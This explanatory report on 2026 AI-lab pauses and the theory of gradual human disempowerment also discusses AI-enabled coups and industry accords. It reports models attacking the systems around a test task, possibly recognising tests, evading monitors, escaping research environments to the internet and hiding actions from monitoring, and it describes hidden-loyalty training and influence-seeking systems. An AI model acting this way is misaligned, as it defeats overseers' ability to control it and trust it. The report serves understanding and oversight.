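A pause can also stop one project without slowing the company down. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models to its most secure research environments. Over the following week, these models' use of computing for reward-based training and experiments fell by 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%. The other models were already using almost three times as much, so their increase offset most of the drop.

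For example, suppose Astra-class models had been using 100 chips and the others 293. Astra's use falls by 59 chips and the others' use rises by 50, about 85% of what Astra lost. The total drops by only about 2%, from 393 chips to 384.

OpenAI thinks researchers moved some of their work to models outside the new restrictions, and researchers' own accounts support this. The figures cover only one week and one kind of computing at one company, and they don't show whether the replacement work was as useful. It may not have been, since researchers presumably had reasons to prefer Astra. The July shutdown, by contrast, closed a service that training in general relied on, and the computing used for reward-based training fell sharply. To slow a company's research, a restriction probably has to cover its computing as a whole and not just one model.

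### The model OpenAI did not release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test that tempted models to attack the systems around a difficult task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none, although Astra may have recognised the test. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

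OpenAI gave up a product while competing fiercely with Anthropic, so the decision was a real sacrifice. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better at evading monitors. This suggests that the underlying problem remains.

The company's defences also had gaps. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it found no easy way out that would also have evaded its monitors. But in a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards for released models. METR and Redwood had not verified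 this by late October.

### Anthropic's delay

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had nevertheless postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

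Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, which may matter more than the six-week pause if they stay there. In KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

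To limit self-improvement, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The rule can delay each round of improvement by two weeks at most, and probably by less, because the previous model can keep working in the meantime. UNN also reports a METR study which found that AI's help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If that is correct, a two-week wait would do little to slow them. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that it will extend the pre-training delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January.

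## Could people lose control of technological change without any machine rebelling?

People could lose control of technological change even if every AI system followed its instructions. They would hand over one decision at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take the decisions back. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. As of late 2026, the theory had little direct evidence, and one of its main critics thought power was much more likely to end up with a few people than with machines.

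### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it, so it gains from keeping them healthy and educated even if its leaders care little about them.

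Oil states show what can happen when a government needs its people less. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its taxpayers and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If most tax came from the profits of AI companies, other governments would be tempted to do the same. AI systems could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. But Norway has stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil, and established democracies might cope with AI revenue in the same way.

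Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed.

Competition would make it hard to hold back. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster rival, and a country may fear falling behind its enemies. Solutions can also create new problems. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would not starve, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

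Under these conditions, people might be rich for a long time and still have little say. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse case, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

### A research institute gives up its choices

As an invented example, suppose a public institute employs 100 researchers to look for new medicines and competes for grants with one other institute.

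First, AI agents take over the coding. The researchers check the code and get more done. Nobody loses a job, but the institute stops hiring junior programmers.

Next, the agents design experiments and run them in an automated laboratory. The institute doesn't replace people who leave, and after ten years only 20 researchers remain. Few students train for the work because they don't expect to find jobs. The remaining staff could not run the laboratory without the agents, so the director no longer worries about a strike.

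Finally, the agents start choosing the problems. They can complete a project in one week, but the institute's committee takes two weeks to choose each one. The rival lets its agents choose, so it finishes three projects for every one the first institute finishes. If the funder divides its money by the number of finished projects, and output rises with budget, the first institute's share falls from 50% to 25% after one round of grants, 10% after two and less than 4% after three. The committee starts approving whatever the agents propose well before then.

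The committee still meets and can legally reject proposals, but its members can't judge them without asking another AI system. The AI agents favour projects that are easy to finish, such as small changes to existing drugs. As a result, patients with difficult diseases lose out, even though nobody chose to abandon them.

In this example, people could intervene through the funder. Its rule creates the pressure, which would disappear if the funder required both institutes to have people choose their projects. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the funder has rivals too, since a country that imposes such a requirement may fall behind one that doesn't. The requirement would then need international agreement.

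People at OpenAI still choose the problems, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has recognised the danger. According to Kahn, he wrote that the main challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

### Getting what we can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It cannot use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure that.

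Christiano expected AI to widen this gap. Police forces would reduce the number of reported crimes, eventually by suppressing complaints. Investors would own ever more valuable shares, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was having an effect. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated to understand. People might never agree on when things had gone wrong, because many would be getting richer.

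He feared a second danger. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training, and a system that sought influence would perform well to get it. Many such systems might do useful jobs for years. Then, during a war or a large cyberattack, so many could fail or stop following instructions at once that people could not recover.

Only the second half of this account involves a wish for power. Even there, unlike in the usual story of a plot, the systems gain influence separately through ordinary work and don't need a shared plan. The Hugging Face attack fits the first half better, because the agents were mostly trying to get a passing score.

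### Was anyone ever in control?

Edward Lee thinks people never controlled technology. In *Are We Losing Control?*, he criticises the belief that technology results from deliberate design, which he calls "digital creationism". Programmers build on other people's tools and libraries, which influence a program more than the programmers' own decisions do. Users then change the product as it changes them. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

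He uses this to explain why privacy laws have achieved so little. They regulate what companies do but don't change users' habits, so people still click "accept" on terms they haven't read. He would rather influence how people use technology, for example through education, and expects bans on particular technologies to fail.

Lee is right that no single group chose the whole result, but governments have sometimes controlled a technology effectively. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though refrigerators and spray cans everywhere used them. Agreement was easier because companies had substitutes. Lee's account therefore works better as a warning about technologies that users love and cannot easily replace, and AI may become one of them.

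### Who would gain?

In the imagined institute, the owner of the new drugs collects the income, and the government gets cheaper research. The AI agents benefit only if they have interests of their own and the work happens to serve them. In most scenarios where people lose control gradually, they start by handing power to AI because some of them profit from it.

A small group could also use AI to take power on purpose. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize a country have always needed many others to help them, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could remove that obstacle:

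- A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- A developer could secretly train models to serve a particular person, then sell them to the army and the government.
- A few people at a leading company or in a government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

Making AI systems more obedient would not prevent any of these, because the systems would be obeying the wrong people. The three authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and prevent any small group from having sole access to the best models.

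The table compares these possibilities with a takeover by machines.

| Scenario | Who intends people to lose power? | What AI systems do | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by machines | AI systems | Act against people | AI systems, if they have interests |
| Coup with AI | A small group | Obey the group | The group |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody | Mostly what institutions ask | Owners and governments at first, possibly no person later |
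| Christiano's measurable goals | Nobody | Pursue whatever people can measure | Whoever the measures reward, at first |
| Lee's coevolution | Nobody | Change along with their users | Varies with the technology |

The most speculative part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is that even owners and governments could eventually lose out. Most of the economy might then consist of AI systems building computers for purposes no person cares about.

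### Would ownership and votes protect people?

Davidson is not convinced by that last step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that owners of companies and land would still receive the profits, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax away more than half. He also sees no reason competition would force anyone to let AI systems own property, since an owner can leave every decision to an AI system and still keep the profits.

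He also doubts that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would let competition push them all aside, because they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This argument applies only to people who own a lot. Davidson agrees that everyone else could lose most of their influence, so he and Kulveit's group disagree mainly about what would happen to the elite.

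David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered the point about ownership in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once owned nearly everything and later became figureheads. These examples show that ownership does not guarantee lasting power, but in both cases the power passed to other people. English kings also lost power through open conflict, in which Parliament's side beheaded one king and drove another out of the country.

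Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the wealth forever. If the economy grew 200-fold, even 1% of it would be twice as much as people have now. But people would be in a weak position if the government and the machine economy had no use for them and competed with them for that 1%.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, but think politicians may depend on AI systems to write laws and explain existing ones. Davidson sees nothing wrong with this if the AI is well aligned, because it might govern better than people. But "well aligned" leaves open whose wishes the AI follows. A system that faithfully serves a ministry may help it get a bigger budget and fewer complaints, which is not necessarily what voters or even the minister want.

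### Machines have replaced workers before

Past automation is a fair reason for doubt. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, yet workers' share of US national income stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people could move on to other work because each of those machines did a narrow task, whereas AI could eventually compete with people for nearly all mental work, including the new jobs.

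The reply is reasonable, but it depends on AI becoming that capable and on robots doing the physical work. Early evidence could also mislead us. In one simplified model in their paper, wages rise while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so good wages in the 2020s would be consistent with both views.

Critics also question why people would accept a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process. Societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. He expects serious social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives, because people will react to what they think is coming.

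Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, and expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and states to use AI to predict and stop protests. But they say much less about how people might win, so Jedlička's objection is a strong reason not to treat the outcome as likely. Conflict would not always protect people, though, because a frightened government might try to restore order by giving AI systems more power.

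A slow process would also leave more time to respond, so Davidson would postpone most work on the problem until we understand it better and can use stronger AI to help. Waiting is risky if people give up the skills and institutions they would need to respond, as the staff of the invented institute did.

### Can anyone measure it?

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test because a rich, peaceful country could be losing control or simply doing well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the two by requiring that people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. This makes the idea clearer, but nobody can observe in advance that a loss is permanent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the concept still needs a formal framework, even for military AI alone.

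Kulveit and colleagues suggested several things to track:

- the share of national income that AI generates, separately from labour and capital
- the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make
- how much money AI systems spend without supervision
- how much widely read or watched material people create
- how complex laws have become

None of these would settle the matter alone. For example, AI could make most of a company's decisions exactly as its customers would want, and laws were complicated long before computers. Duvenaud has described plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much control people are losing over time. Outsiders still lack the basic figures on AI research that Sarma and colleagues found missing.

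The largest measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, worked on it with researchers from Anthropic. They used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' own moral judgments, or lead them to act against their values. In some of these, users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few later regretted it.

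Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the increase may partly reflect changes in who left ratings. Users rated these cases more favorably than the average conversation, so a company that trains its models to please users could make the problem worse.

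Influence over one's own life is different from influence over institutions. A person could use AI wisely every day and still have no say in what a research institute studies. Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two, though their data do not test it. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the AI distorts what those teams value, important work could drift away from human values before any AI system works independently.

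### Attempts to set the pace in 2026

Competition is central to the theory, so agreements to slow down would be the most direct remedy. In early September 2026, Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. According to Kahn, Pachocki also wanted outside auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce the companies' safety rules. Letters such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) can add to the pressure on companies but are not binding.

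On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Evaluators can find problems and warn people about them, but their presence does not oblige a company to train its models more slowly.

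On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In early October, he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

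A few days before the accord, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. The agreement doesn't commit either government to limit anything, but the talks still matter because each country's fear of the other is a common argument against slowing down.

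By early December, the clearest slowdown was Anthropic's unilateral delay in pre-training its next model. The delay is a small test of the claim that companies that hold back lose out to competitors. If Anthropic keeps its customers and its place among the leading companies, others will find it harder to argue that they can't slow down.
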